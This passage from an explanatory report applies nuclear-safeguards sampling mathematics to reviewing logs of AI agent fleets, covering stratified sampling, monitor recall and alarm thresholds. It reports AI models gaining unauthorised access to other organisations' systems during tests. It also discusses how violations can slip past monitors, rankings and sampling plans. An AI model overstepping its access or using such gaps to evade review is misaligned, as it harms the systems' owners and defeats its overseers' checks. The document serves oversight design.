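All of these figures depend on drawing the sample at random, with something like a random number generator. The plant standard distinguishes this from haphazard sampling, in which inspectors pick units without any system and believe the choice is random, though they may be following habits they are unaware of. A reviewer who opens whichever logs are at the top of the screen is also sampling haphazardly.

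Inspectors can also select runs at fixed intervals from a random starting point, which is easier to automate. Reading every 34th log would cover about 3% of the fleet's runs. This can go wrong if violations recur at a similar interval, for example because a faulty scheduled task produces every 34th run.

Reading logs in batches can reduce the chance of finding a violation even more. Suppose that one of the 5,000 agents commits all 100 violations. A random sample of 29,514 runs still has a 95% chance of including at least one, because it makes no difference which agent they belong to. But for convenience, reviewers might instead choose 148 agents at random and read all 200 runs of each. They would read slightly more logs but have only a 148 in 5,000, or 3%, chance of including that agent. The plant standard gives separate formulas for clustered pests when inspectors open whole boxes, but using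 them requires knowing how strongly the pests cluster, which inspectors generally don't.

The standard also forbids inspectors from repeating a correctly drawn sample in the hope of a different result. They may draw again only for a technical reason, such as a suspected sampling mistake. Managers should follow the same rule when they dislike the results of a week's sample.

### An early application to AI chips

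Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, had already applied similar arithmetic to checking computer chips under an imagined AI treaty. The treaty would restrict the training of large AI models and require special features in the chips. Inspectors would pick chips at random from a register and check that each was present and that nobody had tampered with it.

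Baker supposed that there were 2.5 billion such chips, far more than manufacturers were producing at the time, and that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. For comparison, Google had trained its language model PaLM on about 6,000 chips over two months. For a 90% chance of detection, Baker estimated that inspectors would have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. The IAEA's formula gives almost the same result:

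- If a violation needs 100,000 chips, n = 2.5 billion × (1 − 0.1^(1/100,000)) ≈ 57,600.
- If a violation needs 10,000 chips, n = 2.5 billion × (1 − 0.1^(1/10,000)) ≈ 575,600.

Baker used a slightly different formula, which allows inspectors to draw the same chip twice: n = log(1 − p)/log(1 − M/N), where p is the chance of detection and M is the number of chips in a violation. The difference is negligible when the sample is a tiny part of the population, but for the invented fleet, Baker's formula would require 29,956 checks to find at least one of 100 violations, about 440 more than the IAEA's.

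To judge whether such a programme was feasible, Baker compared it with the IAEA's workload, which Baker put at about 140,000 items a year in physical inventories, plus 25,000 seals. The chip inspections would amount to between about a third and three and a half times that workload. Baker called these calculations extremely rough. They depend heavily on the assumption that a violation needs thousands of chips. If 1,000 were enough, inspectors would have to check about 5.75 million.

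## How should checks be divided among agents that carry different risks?

If reviewers gave every run in the invented fleet the same chance of selection, they would spend nine-tenths of their time on read-only runs, which can do the least damage. Safeguards planners handle differences in risk by *stratification*, in which they sort the items into groups, called strata, and calculate a separate sample size for each.

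Bevill and colleagues explain that the items in a stratum should contain similar amounts of nuclear material and be measurable with the same instruments. Large containers go into one stratum and small ones into another, so that each stratum's average is close to the real contents of its items. Financial auditors stratify for a similar reason. According to the international standard quoted in Open Risk Manual's *Auditing Standards for Stratified Sampling*, stratifying reduces the variation within each group, so auditors can use a smaller sample without increasing the risk of error.

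### Splitting the goal amount

The formula for a single stratum gives a sample large enough to detect the whole goal amount, M, in that stratum. But a diverter could take a little from each of several strata, which would make the chance of detection in any one of them lower than planned. The IAEA manual acknowledges this problem and proves that the plan as a whole still works.

Suppose stratum k has N_k items, each containing an amount x_k. In this notation, the formula for the sample size, n_k, is:

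n_k = N_k(1 − β^(x_k/M))

Any one item in the stratum then stays out of the sample with probability 1 − n_k/N_k, which equals β^(x_k/M). A diverter who takes an amount M_k from this stratum has to tamper with M_k/x_k items. The chance that all of them escape is about:

(β^(x_k/M))^(M_k/x_k) = β^(M_k/M)

The content of an item, x_k, has cancelled out. Because inspectors draw the samples separately, the chance of finding nothing in any stratum is the product of these terms:

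β^(M₁/M) × β^(M₂/M) × … = β^((M₁ + M₂ + …)/M) = β

The last step holds because the amounts taken from the strata add up to M.

In effect, the plan makes every kilogram equally risky to take. A diverter who uses large containers needs fewer of them, but inspectors are more likely to check each one. If M is 1,500 kg and β is 5%, each kilogram taken multiplies the diverter's chance of escaping detection by about 0.998, whichever container it comes from.

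The manual illustrates this with the fuel plant whose 12,000 powder containers appeared in the previous section. The plant has seven strata, and the last three columns of the table show three ways of taking 1,500 kg from them.

| Stratum | Containers | Uranium in each (kg) | Checks | Strategy 1 (kg) | Strategy 2 (kg) | Strategy 3 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powder received | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
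| Pellets shipped | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| Solid waste | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Scrap, opening stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Sludge, opening stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Scrap, closing stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Sludge, closing stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| **Chance of finding nothing** | | | | **0.0443** | **0.0494** | **0.0430** |

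Under the second strategy, inspectors have a 45% chance of missing the diversion from the powder, 14% for the pellets and 81% for the scrap. Multiplying these gives a less than 5% chance of missing all of them. The results for all three strategies are slightly below the planned 5% because the planner rounds every sample size up. The manual also makes a small error by calculating the sludge at 4 kg per container instead of 5 kg. Correcting it changes the results for the first and third strategies to 4.66% and 4.85%.

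### Planning for the worst case

Rudolf Avenhaus, one of the manual's main contributors, used game theory to reach nearly the same plan. In his version, the diverter chooses the items that give the best chance of escape, and the inspector chooses sample sizes to make that chance as small as possible. Game theorists call this a *minimax* solution because it minimises the maximum.

If every check costs the same, the inspector should divide the checks in proportion to the total material in each stratum, which is the number of items times the amount per item:

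n_k = total checks × N_k x_k / (N₁x₁ + N₂x₂ + …)

The powder stratum holds 240,000 of the plant's 502,400 kg, so it gets 48% of the checks. For a 95% chance of detection, the minimax plan needs about 1,002 checks. It assigns 479 to the powder and 477 to the pellets, compared with 470 and 475 in the first plan. Each of the other strata gets the same number of checks in both plans.

The two rules agree because one container holds only a small part of the goal amount. When x_k/M is small, 1 − β^(x_k/M) is close to (x_k/M) × ln(1/β). For a 95% chance of detection, ln(1/β) is about 3, so both rules give n_k ≈ 3N_k x_k/M. The previous section's rule of thumb, 3N/d, is the same formula for one stratum.

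The manual adds that once the planner has fixed M and β, differences in the cost of a check don't change the sample sizes. A diverter could take the whole goal amount from any stratum that holds enough, so each of these strata needs a sample large enough to detect that, even if its checks are expensive. The product result shows that samples of this size are also sufficient. If payment logs took 30 minutes to read instead of 10, the fleet's reviewers would still have to read as many of them. Only a higher β or a larger goal amount would reduce the number.

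### The fleet in three strata

For the fleet, the amount per item is the possible harm per run (0.1, 1 or 20 points), the goal amount is 100 points a week and β is 5%. The last column shows what would happen if reviewers read the same total number of logs but sampled all runs at the same rate.

| Group of runs | Runs a week | Checks | Sampling rate | Chance of detecting 100 points of harm | Same chance at a uniform rate |
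|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 900,000 | 2,693 | 0.3% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| Code-changing | 90,000 | 2,657 | 3% | 95% | 63% |
| Payment or production access | 10,000 | 4,508 | 45% | 95% | 5% |

The plan needs 9,858 checks, or about 1% of all runs. At ten minutes per log, that is 1,643 hours a week, full-time work for about 41 people. Payment runs are 1% of the total but take 46% of the checks. If reviewers spread the same number of checks evenly across all runs, they would read only about 99 payment runs and, if five payment runs contained violations, would almost certainly miss all five. A 95% chance of catching at least one of the five at a uniform rate would take the 451,000 checks calculated earlier, about 46 times as many as the stratified plan.

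The guarantee also covers violations spread across different kinds of runs, such as the earlier example of two in payment runs, 40 in code-changing runs and 200 in read-only runs. The chances of missing all the violations in each group are 30%, 30% and 55% respectively, so the chance of missing all of them across the three groups is the product, 5%.

In this fleet, the minimax rule no longer matches the first one, because a single payment run can do a fifth of the goal amount of harm, which is too much for the approximation to hold. The simplified formula, 3N_k x_k/M, gives about 5,992 checks of payment runs instead of 4,508, and a 99% chance of detection instead of 95%. An organisation with a few very powerful agents should therefore use the first formula, which reaches the same goal with less reading.

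Dividing a stratum further can also help. Suppose 2,000 of the payment runs could each do 60 points of harm and the other 8,000 only 10. The average is still 20, so a planner who keeps them in one stratum would still ask for 4,508 checks. But two violations among the larger runs would reach the goal amount, and reviewers would have only a 70% chance of finding at least one. With separate strata, 1,669 checks of the larger runs and 2,071 of the smaller ones would restore the chance of detection to 95%, and the total would be 768 checks lower.

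Very small strata, by contrast, increase the number of checks because the planner rounds each sample up to a whole number. If each of 4,500 read-only agents formed its own stratum of 200 runs, each would need at least one check, for a total of at least 4,500 checks instead of 2,693.

Stratification saves much less when the aim is to estimate how often something happens. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) combines human reviews with ratings by an AI model. Sampling two strata at different rates, instead of using a single rate for both, reduced the number of human reviews by up to 12.9%. The rules for dividing checks also differ. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) describes three ways to divide an audit of AI outputs, none of which accounts for how much harm an item could do: equally among the strata, in proportion to their size, or by Neyman allocation,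 which favours large strata with varied results.

For the fleet, sampling in proportion to size is the same as a uniform rate. Equal shares of 3,286 checks would work far better, with an 86% chance of detection in the worst case. This is partly luck, because the three groups have similar amounts of total possible harm (90,000, 90,000 and 200,000 points).

### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof depends on leaving M/x_k unrounded, but the formula in the IAEA's current glossary rounds it up to a whole number of defects. Rounding up is safe for a single stratum but not for several, because the diverter can make up a small shortfall in another stratum.

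The enrichment plant described by Bevill and colleagues shows the size of the gap. One cylinder of enriched uranium holds 80% of a significant quantity, and one of depleted uranium holds 27%. Rounded up, the number of tampered cylinders needed to divert a significant quantity is two in the enriched stratum or four in the depleted one. If inspectors always recognise a tampered cylinder, a 90% chance of detection in each stratum requires the 342 checks of enriched cylinders calculated earlier and 307 checks of the 700 depleted ones. But a diverter could take one cylinder of each kind, which together hold more than a significant quantity, and have an 18% chance of escape instead of 10%. Using the unrounded numbers raises the samples to 421 and 322 and reduces the chance of escape to 8.5%.

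This problem doesn't arise for the fleet because 100 points is a whole multiple of 0.1, 1 and 20. If managers decided that a payment run could do 40 points of harm, M/x would be 2.5. They should use 2.5, which gives 6,983 checks, rather than round up to 3, which gives 6,316.

Bevill and colleagues' own calculation uses much smaller samples and imperfect instruments. Inspectors measure 29 of 700 depleted uranium cylinders, 44 of 500 enriched ones and 64 of 600 natural ones. If the diverter takes everything from one stratum, the chance of detection is lowest for natural uranium, at 13.2%. The mixture described earlier lowers the chance of detection to 11.2%. The diverter takes 0.202 of a significant quantity from the depleted uranium, with a 2.6% chance of detection, and 0.798 from the enriched uranium, with an 8.8% chance.

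This mixture uses no natural uranium, although that is the easiest stratum to steal from if the diverter uses only one. One natural cylinder also holds 80% of a significant quantity, but inspectors measure a larger share of the natural cylinders than of the enriched ones (10.7% compared with 8.8%), so the diverter does better to empty one enriched cylinder and take the rest from elsewhere. The chance of detection is low mostly because the samples are small. Splitting the diversion lowers it by only two percentage points.

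Splitting a diversion across strata matters more in the other example, which has four strata of plutonium. The chance of detecting a diversion from any single stratum is at least 90.8%, but it falls to 84.6% if the diverter uses the mixture of strata that is hardest to detect.

### Finding the worst mixture

When checks can miss partial thefts, no simple formula gives the diverter's best mixture, and ordinary optimisation programs can settle on a mixture that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. Bevill and colleagues therefore divided the amount taken from each stratum into 100 steps, calculated the lowest chance of detection at each step, and then searched the combinations in two ways.

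The brute-force method tries every combination. Dropping some steps that no diverter would choose left 810,000 combinations for the enrichment plant, and the search took 15 seconds. Each further stratum can multiply the number of combinations by 100, so the method soon becomes impractical.

Dynamic programming, the other method, combines the strata two at a time. A diverter could take half a significant quantity from the depleted and enriched uranium in many proportions, but only the mixture with the lowest chance of detection matters. Taking a given amount from the natural uranium multiplies the chance of escape by the same factor for every mixture, so it doesn't change which one is best for the diverter. The program keeps that mixture for each total amount and discards the rest. It then treats the two strata as one and combines them with the third, and so on. The work grows in proportion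 to the number of strata instead of exponentially. In the enrichment example, this method gave the same answer in less than 0.3 seconds, although the researchers had not yet proved that it always finds the worst case.

Both methods tend to overstate the chance of detection because they ignore amounts that lie between the steps. In the plutonium example, a coarse grid gave 90.8%, as if mixing strata made no difference, and only finer grids gave the 84.6%. A planner using either method should keep making the steps smaller until the result stops falling. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* (Annadevula and Aghara, 2022) presents algorithms that calculate the chance for a whole facility without first working out a curve for each stratum.

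### Runs in the wrong stratum

These calculations all assume that every item is in the right stratum. Suppose a mistake in the permission settings lets 100 runs in the read-only group make payments. Reviewers sample that group at 0.3%, so they have only a 1.5% chance of finding any of five violations among those runs, instead of 95%.

Rules that assign risk levels are sometimes wrong. In *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), reviewers rated 300 software-engineering runs that a fixed rule had sorted into high, medium and low risk. Their ratings matched the rule's for 92.7% of the runs and differed for about 22. This agreement rate may not apply elsewhere, because the sample included every high-risk and low-risk run, but the researchers chose the medium-risk runs for features such as possible losses or unresolved outcomes.

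Putting a run in too high a group is a much less serious mistake than putting it in too low a group. Moving 100 harmless read-only runs into the payment group adds about 45 checks, or seven and a half hours of reading. The organisation should therefore choose the higher group when it is unsure where a run belongs. A program can also compare every run's group with the permissions the agent actually had, which would catch the mistake with the payments.

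Permissions don't reveal every risk, however. An agent that only drafts marketing emails may seem harmless, but its draft could go to customers who have refused such messages. Some risks are visible in a single output, a proposed action or a sequence of actions. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) distinguishes these from risks that a checker can see only by reconstructing the state of the whole workflow. Only 73 of the 4,636 cases in six earlier sets of safety tests involved risks of the second kind. A sorting rule could therefore do well on those tests and still put runs with such risks in the wrong group.

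Random checks can help find these mistakes if reviewers also ask whether a run could have done more harm than its group allows. If 1% of the read-only runs were in the wrong group, a weekly sample of 2,693 would contain about 27 of them. If only 100 runs were in the wrong group, the sample would have a 26% chance of including at least one.

### Why every stratum keeps some random checks

Ending checks on read-only runs would cut the reading by 27%, but reviewers would then have no chance of finding violations in those runs, and 1,000 such violations are enough to reach the goal amount. Extra checks in the other groups would not make up for this.

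Even a stratum that holds less than the goal amount can be worth checking. The fuel plant's waste contains only 1,200 kg of uranium, and inspectors check three of its 2,770 containers. If they skipped the waste, a diverter could in principle take all 1,200 kg unnoticed and would need only 300 kg from elsewhere to reach the goal amount. The chance of escaping detection would rise from 5% to about 55%.

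A single check per stratum is not enough either. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* sets a minimum of one audit for every non-empty stratum. But if the read-only runs contained 1,000 violations, one check would have about a 0.1% chance of finding any of them. The minimum for each stratum should be calculated from the goal amount.

Another option is to rank all runs by risk and read only those at the top, which can work well for ordinary mistakes. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) compares ways of choosing AI answers for review when there is time to check only 20% of them. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unreviewed, while ranking by estimated risk left about 60%. A ranking that also considered an error's impact and how much a reviewer could do about it left about the same share, but did better on a measure of the exposure remaining after review (0.716, compared with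 0.881 for risk alone, where lower is better). This supports weighting checks by possible harm, as the safeguards formula does.

But under any such ranking, the other 80% of the answers have no chance of review. Someone who learned how the ranking works could keep every violation below the cut-off, and a mistake in the risk scores could also hide violations. Reviewers can still read the highest-ranked runs, but they should also read the random sample in each group.

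## What if a check misses the violation in front of it?

The sample sizes so far assume that a reviewer who opens a log recognises any violation in it. But a plan can fail either because the sample contains no violations or because reviewers miss those it does contain. In the IAEA's terms, the *selection probability* is the chance that the sample includes at least one defective item, and the *identification probability* is the chance that a test recognises a defect. The IAEA combines the two to get the *detection probability*.

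Anthropic had both kinds of failure in 2026, after its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In July the company reported three such incidents, which it had found by scanning about 141,000 logs from tests where it thought a model could have reached the internet. In August it found a fourth in a set of logs that the scan had left out, which was a failure of selection. Anthropic also tried new monitors on the logs of the incidents, and they would have missed one of the incidents. This was a failure of identification, because the monitors had been given the right log.

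### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA sorts defects by how much material is missing from an item. In a gross defect, all or most of it is gone; in a partial defect, some fraction remains; in a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing. Someone who wants to take a fixed total amount of material can create a few gross defects, which are easy to recognise but unlikely to be in the sample, or many bias defects, which are almost certain to be in the sample but which only a precise instrument can recognise.

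*Stochastic Model Simulation for Evaluation Of Spent Fuel Pond Inventory Verification Sampling* (Joyce, Annadevula and colleagues, 2021) works through this choice for the pond described earlier, which holds 2,500 fuel assemblies of 96 pins each. A thief needs 384 pins. Inspectors check 100 assemblies: ten with an instrument that detects only an empty assembly, 65 with one that detects a loss of about 30% of the pins, and 25 with one that detects a single missing pin.

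If the thief empties four assemblies, all 100 checks could detect the theft, but so few assemblies are empty that the chance of detection is only 15%. If the thief takes one pin from each of 384 assemblies, the chance is 98%, even though only 25 checks could detect a loss that small. The chance is lowest, at 13%, when the thief takes 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies. Taking one more pin from each would raise it to 40%, because the second instrument could then detect the loss.

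This is why inspectors combine many crude measurements with a few precise ones. A crude test can detect a gross defect, but inspectors need a large sample to find one when there are only a handful. Small defects require a precise test, but a small sample is enough because it takes many of them to add up to a significant amount of missing material. The IAEA's "nested" sampling plans therefore divide the total sample among two or three methods and use the most precise one as little as possible.

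### The three-standard-deviation rule

A real instrument's chance of detecting a defect rises gradually with the size of the defect. Bevill and colleagues describe how the IAEA accounts for this. Each instrument has a relative standard deviation, δ, which is the typical size of its error as a share of the amount it measures. An item counts as defective if its measurement is more than three standard deviations below the declared amount. If δ is 5% and a cylinder is declared at 8,000 kg, the limit is 15% below that, or 6,800 kg. A cylinder that held the full 8,000 kg would read below that limit about once in 740 measurements.

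Suppose a diverter takes the goal amount, M, in equal parts from d items that should each contain x. The share missing from each is s = M/(xd). The readings then scatter around the true content, (1 − s)x, and the chance that one falls below the limit is:

identification probability = 1 − Φ((3δ − s) / ((1 − s)δ))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a normally distributed reading is less than z standard deviations above its average. When the missing share is exactly 3δ, the formula gives 50%. (If the operator has understated a delivery in order to hide a later theft, the item contains too much, and 1 + s replaces 1 − s.)

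The table applies the formula to the natural uranium in Bevill and colleagues' enrichment plant. The plant has 600 cylinders of 8,000 kg each, and the goal amount is 10,000 kg. Inspectors measure 40 cylinders with a 15% instrument, 20 with a 5% instrument and four with a 0.2% instrument.

| Cylinders tampered with | Missing from each | Identified by 15% instrument | Identified by 5% instrument | Identified by 0.2% instrument | Chance of detection |
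|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 kg | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 20.2% |
| 4 | 2,500 kg | 9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 17.2% |
| 14 | 714 kg | 0.4% | 9% | over 99.9% | 13.2% |
| 50 | 200 kg | 0.2% | 0.5% | over 99.9% | 30.5% |
| 600 | 17 kg | 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 17.0% |

The planner again uses the lowest chance of detection, the 13.2% from the previous section, which occurs when the diversion is spread across 14 cylinders. Each cylinder would be missing about 9% of its uranium, a loss that the 15% instrument almost never detects and the 5% instrument usually misses. The 64 measurements are about as likely to detect this diversion as six perfect ones would be.

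### What if the defects are unequal?

The formula assumes that the diverter takes the same amount from every tampered item. According to Joyce and colleagues, the IAEA has made this assumption to keep the mathematics simple, reasoning that unequal amounts would not drastically change the chance of detection. Joyce and colleagues tested the assumption with a program that simulates a pond containing some tampered assemblies, draws a random sample, and records whether any instrument would recognise a defect. The program repeats this thousands of times, and the share of trials with a detection estimates the detection probability.

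In the unequal example, a thief takes four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of ten others, in a pond of 2,000 assemblies. A sampling plan designed for a 50% chance of detection under the equal assumption caught this theft 91% of the time. But this scheme is a poor one for the thief because it involves 31 assemblies. If the thief instead takes 95 pins from each of four assemblies and four pins from a fifth, the same method gives a 45% chance of detection. The equal assumption can therefore overstate the chance of detection, here by about five percentage points.

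Krieger and colleagues had suggested that using the less precise instruments first would lower the chance of detection. The simulation gave a 91% chance in either order. Joyce and colleagues, including Krieger, traced the discrepancy to an error in the earlier formula and then proved that the order makes no difference.

*Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), by Gazze, Aghara and colleagues, tested the equal assumption with typical IAEA inspection data and found "significant complexity" in how well partial-defect measurements work. The researchers also questioned whether identification follows the normal curve in the formula. They measured reactor fuel with a gamma-ray spectrometer as plates were removed from it, and fitted other curves to the results. Measuring how well a check works is even more important for agents, because there is no theory of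 how a monitor's errors should be distributed.

### Recall and the number of checks

For a fleet of agents, recall takes the place of identification probability. Suppose reviewers read a share f of the logs in a group and recognise a share q of the violations they read. Each violation then has a chance of qf of being found, and the chance of missing all d of them is about (1 − qf)^d. To keep the planned detection probability, the organisation has to divide the sampling rate by the recall:

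f = (1 − β^(1/d)) / q

The table shows the effect on the invented fleet's plan, which is meant to have a 95% chance of detecting 100 points of harm.

| Recall | Read-only checks | Code-changing checks | Payment or production checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,693 | 2,657 | 4,508 | 9,858 |
| 0.8 | 3,366 | 3,321 | 5,634 | 12,321 |
| 0.5 | 5,385 | 5,313 | 9,015 | 19,713 |
| 0.2 | 13,461 | 13,281 | 10,000 (all) | 36,742 |

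With a recall of 0.8, the plan needs about 51 full-time reviewers instead of 41. If the organisation kept to the original 9,858 checks, its chance of detection would be between 89% and 91%, depending on the group. The IAEA's glossary similarly warns that a sample sized for a 90% chance of detection may achieve less, because the sample-size formula leaves out the identification probability.

Reading more logs cannot always make up for low recall, because the number of logs is limited. If recall is below about 0.45, reviewers cannot reach a 95% chance of finding at least one of five violations in the payment group, even if they read all 10,000 logs. With a recall of 0.2, their chance would be only 67% (1 − 0.8⁵). A second reading would help only if the second reader tends to notice different things from the first.

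Combining quick checks with precise ones, as nuclear inspectors do, can help here. Suppose a monitor with a recall of 0.2 checks every payment run, while reviewers with a recall of 0.8 read a random sample. If the two miss violations independently and reviewers confirm every correct flag, they need to sample 3,918 logs for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation, compared with 5,634 without the monitor. A weak monitor can therefore be useful if it covers everything, though reviewing its false alarms would take up some of the time saved.

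The formula also treats every violation as equally easy to recognise. Suppose there are five equally common kinds of violation, and reviewers recognise 95% of each of the first four kinds but only 20% of the fifth. Average recall is then 0.8. But if all five violations in a week's payment runs are of the fifth kind, 5,634 checks have a 45% chance of finding one, not 95%. Nuclear planners assume the number of defects that is hardest to detect, and an organisation can likewise plan for the kind of violation its checks are most likely to miss.

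### An AI judge that caught about one problem in five

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, measured how many problems an automated check caught in a commercial agent that takes food and drink orders. They studied a Singapore coffee brand's version, which serves customers in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations from 34 kinds of scenario, such as cancelled orders and strict diets. An AI judge scored each conversation, and an automatic gate passed or failed it. For comparison, people read the full transcripts, including the agent's use of tools.

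In one batch, the human readers found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them, or 22%. With so few problems, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, people confirmed 23 distinct defects, but the gate had not failed any of the conversations. Across all batches, the researchers estimate that the system caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

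The judge had detected many of the problems. Across 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the contents of the customer's cart or the step where the customer confirms the order. But the judge could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes made the gate fail a conversation, because the gate reacted only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. An organisation that tested only whether the judge detected problems would have greatly overestimated the recall of the whole system.

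The system was better at detecting problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, than problems that required comparing several turns, such as the agent adding something to the cart that the customer hadn't ordered.

These figures come from one agent, and the test conversations deliberately included many of the difficult scenarios. The zero-out-of-23 result also depends on one analyst's reading. Zhang and colleagues mostly counted recurring problems, whereas a sampling plan needs the share of individual bad runs that a check detects. The recall of 0.2 in the table above is therefore an example of poor recall, not a measured value for runs.

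People also miss defects. Two annotators independently read 80 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores. One flagged 15 as defective and the other flagged nine, with eight flagged by both. If every flag was correct, the first annotator missed one of the nine defects the second found, and the second missed seven of the 15 the first found. An organisation can use double reading like this on real runs to estimate the share of faults its reviewers catch, but it only works for common faults. If 100 of a million runs contain violations, two people who each read the same 10,000 logs can expect to see only one.

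### Measuring recall with planted cases

To measure how often a check misses rare violations, an organisation needs logs that it already knows are bad. It can create them, mix them with ordinary logs and count how many the check detects. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) used this approach to test monitoring of an AI system for financial audits. The researchers generated 120 bundles of realistic audit documents and planted 100 errors in them. The results with and without the errors were statistically indistinguishable, which the researchers could tell only because they knew where the errors were.

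A small test leaves a lot of uncertainty about a monitor's recall. If the monitor flags 16 of 20 planted cases, its measured recall is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.58 to 0.92. If it flags 80 of 100, the interval narrows to between 0.71 and 0.87. A cautious planner would use the lower end. For the fleet, using a recall of 0.71 instead of 0.8 raises the number of checks from 12,321 to about 13,900.

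The test should also cover every step between the log and the final decision. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of planted cases, a filter passes on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 75% of what reaches them. The whole process then catches only 54% of planted cases, although the company could truthfully report that its monitor catches 90%.

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes this criticism of the companies that build the most advanced models. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, looked at offline monitoring, in which monitors review what agents did after the fact. As far as it knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about theirs. Anthropic reported how often its monitors flag planted cases, but not how many of those cases get past later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reported that its monitor flags every log that employees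 had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this means little if employees notice only the obvious cases. It concludes that outsiders cannot tell from these figures how well either system works, and it makes five recommendations:

- Report what share of model outputs the company monitors in each type of deployment.
- Report what share of planted cases the system sends to human review.
- Report what share of those cases the reviewers escalate.
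- Report how long it takes to detect an attack.
- Make sure that planted cases resemble the attacks a real model might carry out.

The first figure is f in the formula, and the second multiplied by the third is q. An outsider could use these numbers to calculate a detection probability. The fourth figure matters because even a monitor with perfect recall may raise the alarm too late to prevent the harm.

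Published figures still depend on the company's own tests. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators the same access as employees, so they can examine which agents the monitors cover, how reliably the monitors flag harmful behaviour and what happens to the flags. In a first trial in March 2026, one person from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks testing some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several vulnerabilities the company hadn't known about.

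### Do planted cases resemble real ones?

GovAI's fifth recommendation is the hardest to follow. In *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found that one monitor's measured miss rate ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they made the planted cases. The invented fleet would need about 9,960 checks at the low end of that range and 12,800 at the high end. The miss rate for real violations may not be close to either figure, so even planning for the higher number of checks may not be enough.

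Griffin and colleagues give three reasons why planted cases are only stand-ins. The agent might not produce such logs in normal use, the test environment differs from the real one, and the evaluators decide in advance what harm the agent should do. These differences can make planted cases easier or harder to recognise than real ones.

Making the cases deliberately difficult doesn't settle the matter, because if the monitor misses many of them, the company can dismiss the result as unrealistic. A good result on easier cases doesn't prove that the monitor would cope with harder ones. Griffin and colleagues argue that evaluators should explain why results on their planted cases are evidence about real use, but they consider how to do this convincingly an open problem.

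Real incidents make a more realistic test. Anthropic's new monitors would have caught all but one of the incidents, but the one they would have missed worried the company most. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Anthropic's pre-release tests had not covered the incidents. The company has since added tests for them and thinks it likely that other gaps remain.

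An organisation can add every violation it discovers to its test cases, but this collection will contain only violations that somebody noticed. GovAI found the same weakness in OpenAI's comparison with its employees' flags. If a kind of violation has escaped both the monitors and the reviewers, it will be missing from the test set, and the measured recall will be too high.

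## Where should the alarm threshold be set?

Recall measures only the share of violations that a monitor flags, so a monitor that flagged every run would have perfect recall and be useless. Someone also has to set an alarm threshold, which is how suspicious a run must look before a reviewer opens it. The threshold determines how many runs without violations the reviewers have to read.

Lowering the threshold reduces β, the chance of a miss, but increases α, the chance of a false alarm. The Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a group of outside experts appointed by the IAEA's director general, recommends a detection probability of at least 90 to 95% with a false-alarm rate below 5%. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman report in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014) that some critics find this too lax, since 5 to 10% of diversions could go unnoticed. But requiring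 a higher detection probability with the same instruments would cause more false alarms, which interrupt a plant's work. Past experience suggests that operators may then ignore the alarms or switch them off.

Lyman, one of the three, had earlier taken a harder line in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (2005). He argued that people had come to accept false alarms at airports after the attacks of September 2001, and should accept more of them where plutonium is at stake. But airports employ staff to deal with each alarm on the spot, and a threshold is too low if nobody has time to investigate what it flags.

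### Material unaccounted for

The trade-off is easiest to see in a nuclear plant's material balance, where the threshold applies to a single number, the *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Each of these terms contains measurement errors, so MUF is rarely zero even when nothing is missing. The IAEA manual calculates the size of these errors for a simplified plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel. In one accounting period, the plant receives 40 batches of 10 kg. It ships 18 product batches of 22 kg and 16 waste batches of 0.25 kg, so 400 kg goes in and 400 kg comes out. The errors give MUF a standard deviation of 2.585 kg.

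Most of this comes from systematic errors, such as those from a badly calibrated instrument, which affect every batch in the same way. For one incoming batch, the standard deviation is 0.044 kg for the systematic error and 0.109 kg for the random error. Random errors partly cancel, so over 40 batches they grow only to √40 × 0.109, or about 0.7 kg. The systematic error adds up in full, to 40 × 0.044, or about 1.8 kg.

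### The smallest loss a balance can reliably show

Suppose that the errors in MUF follow a normal curve with standard deviation σ. If nothing is missing, the curve is centred on zero. For a false-alarm probability of 5%, the threshold T must have 5% of that curve above it:

T = 1.645σ

If an amount L is missing, the curve is centred on L instead. Inspectors miss the loss whenever MUF still comes out below T. For this to happen only 5% of the time, L must be another 1.645σ above the threshold:

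L = T + 1.645σ = 3.29σ

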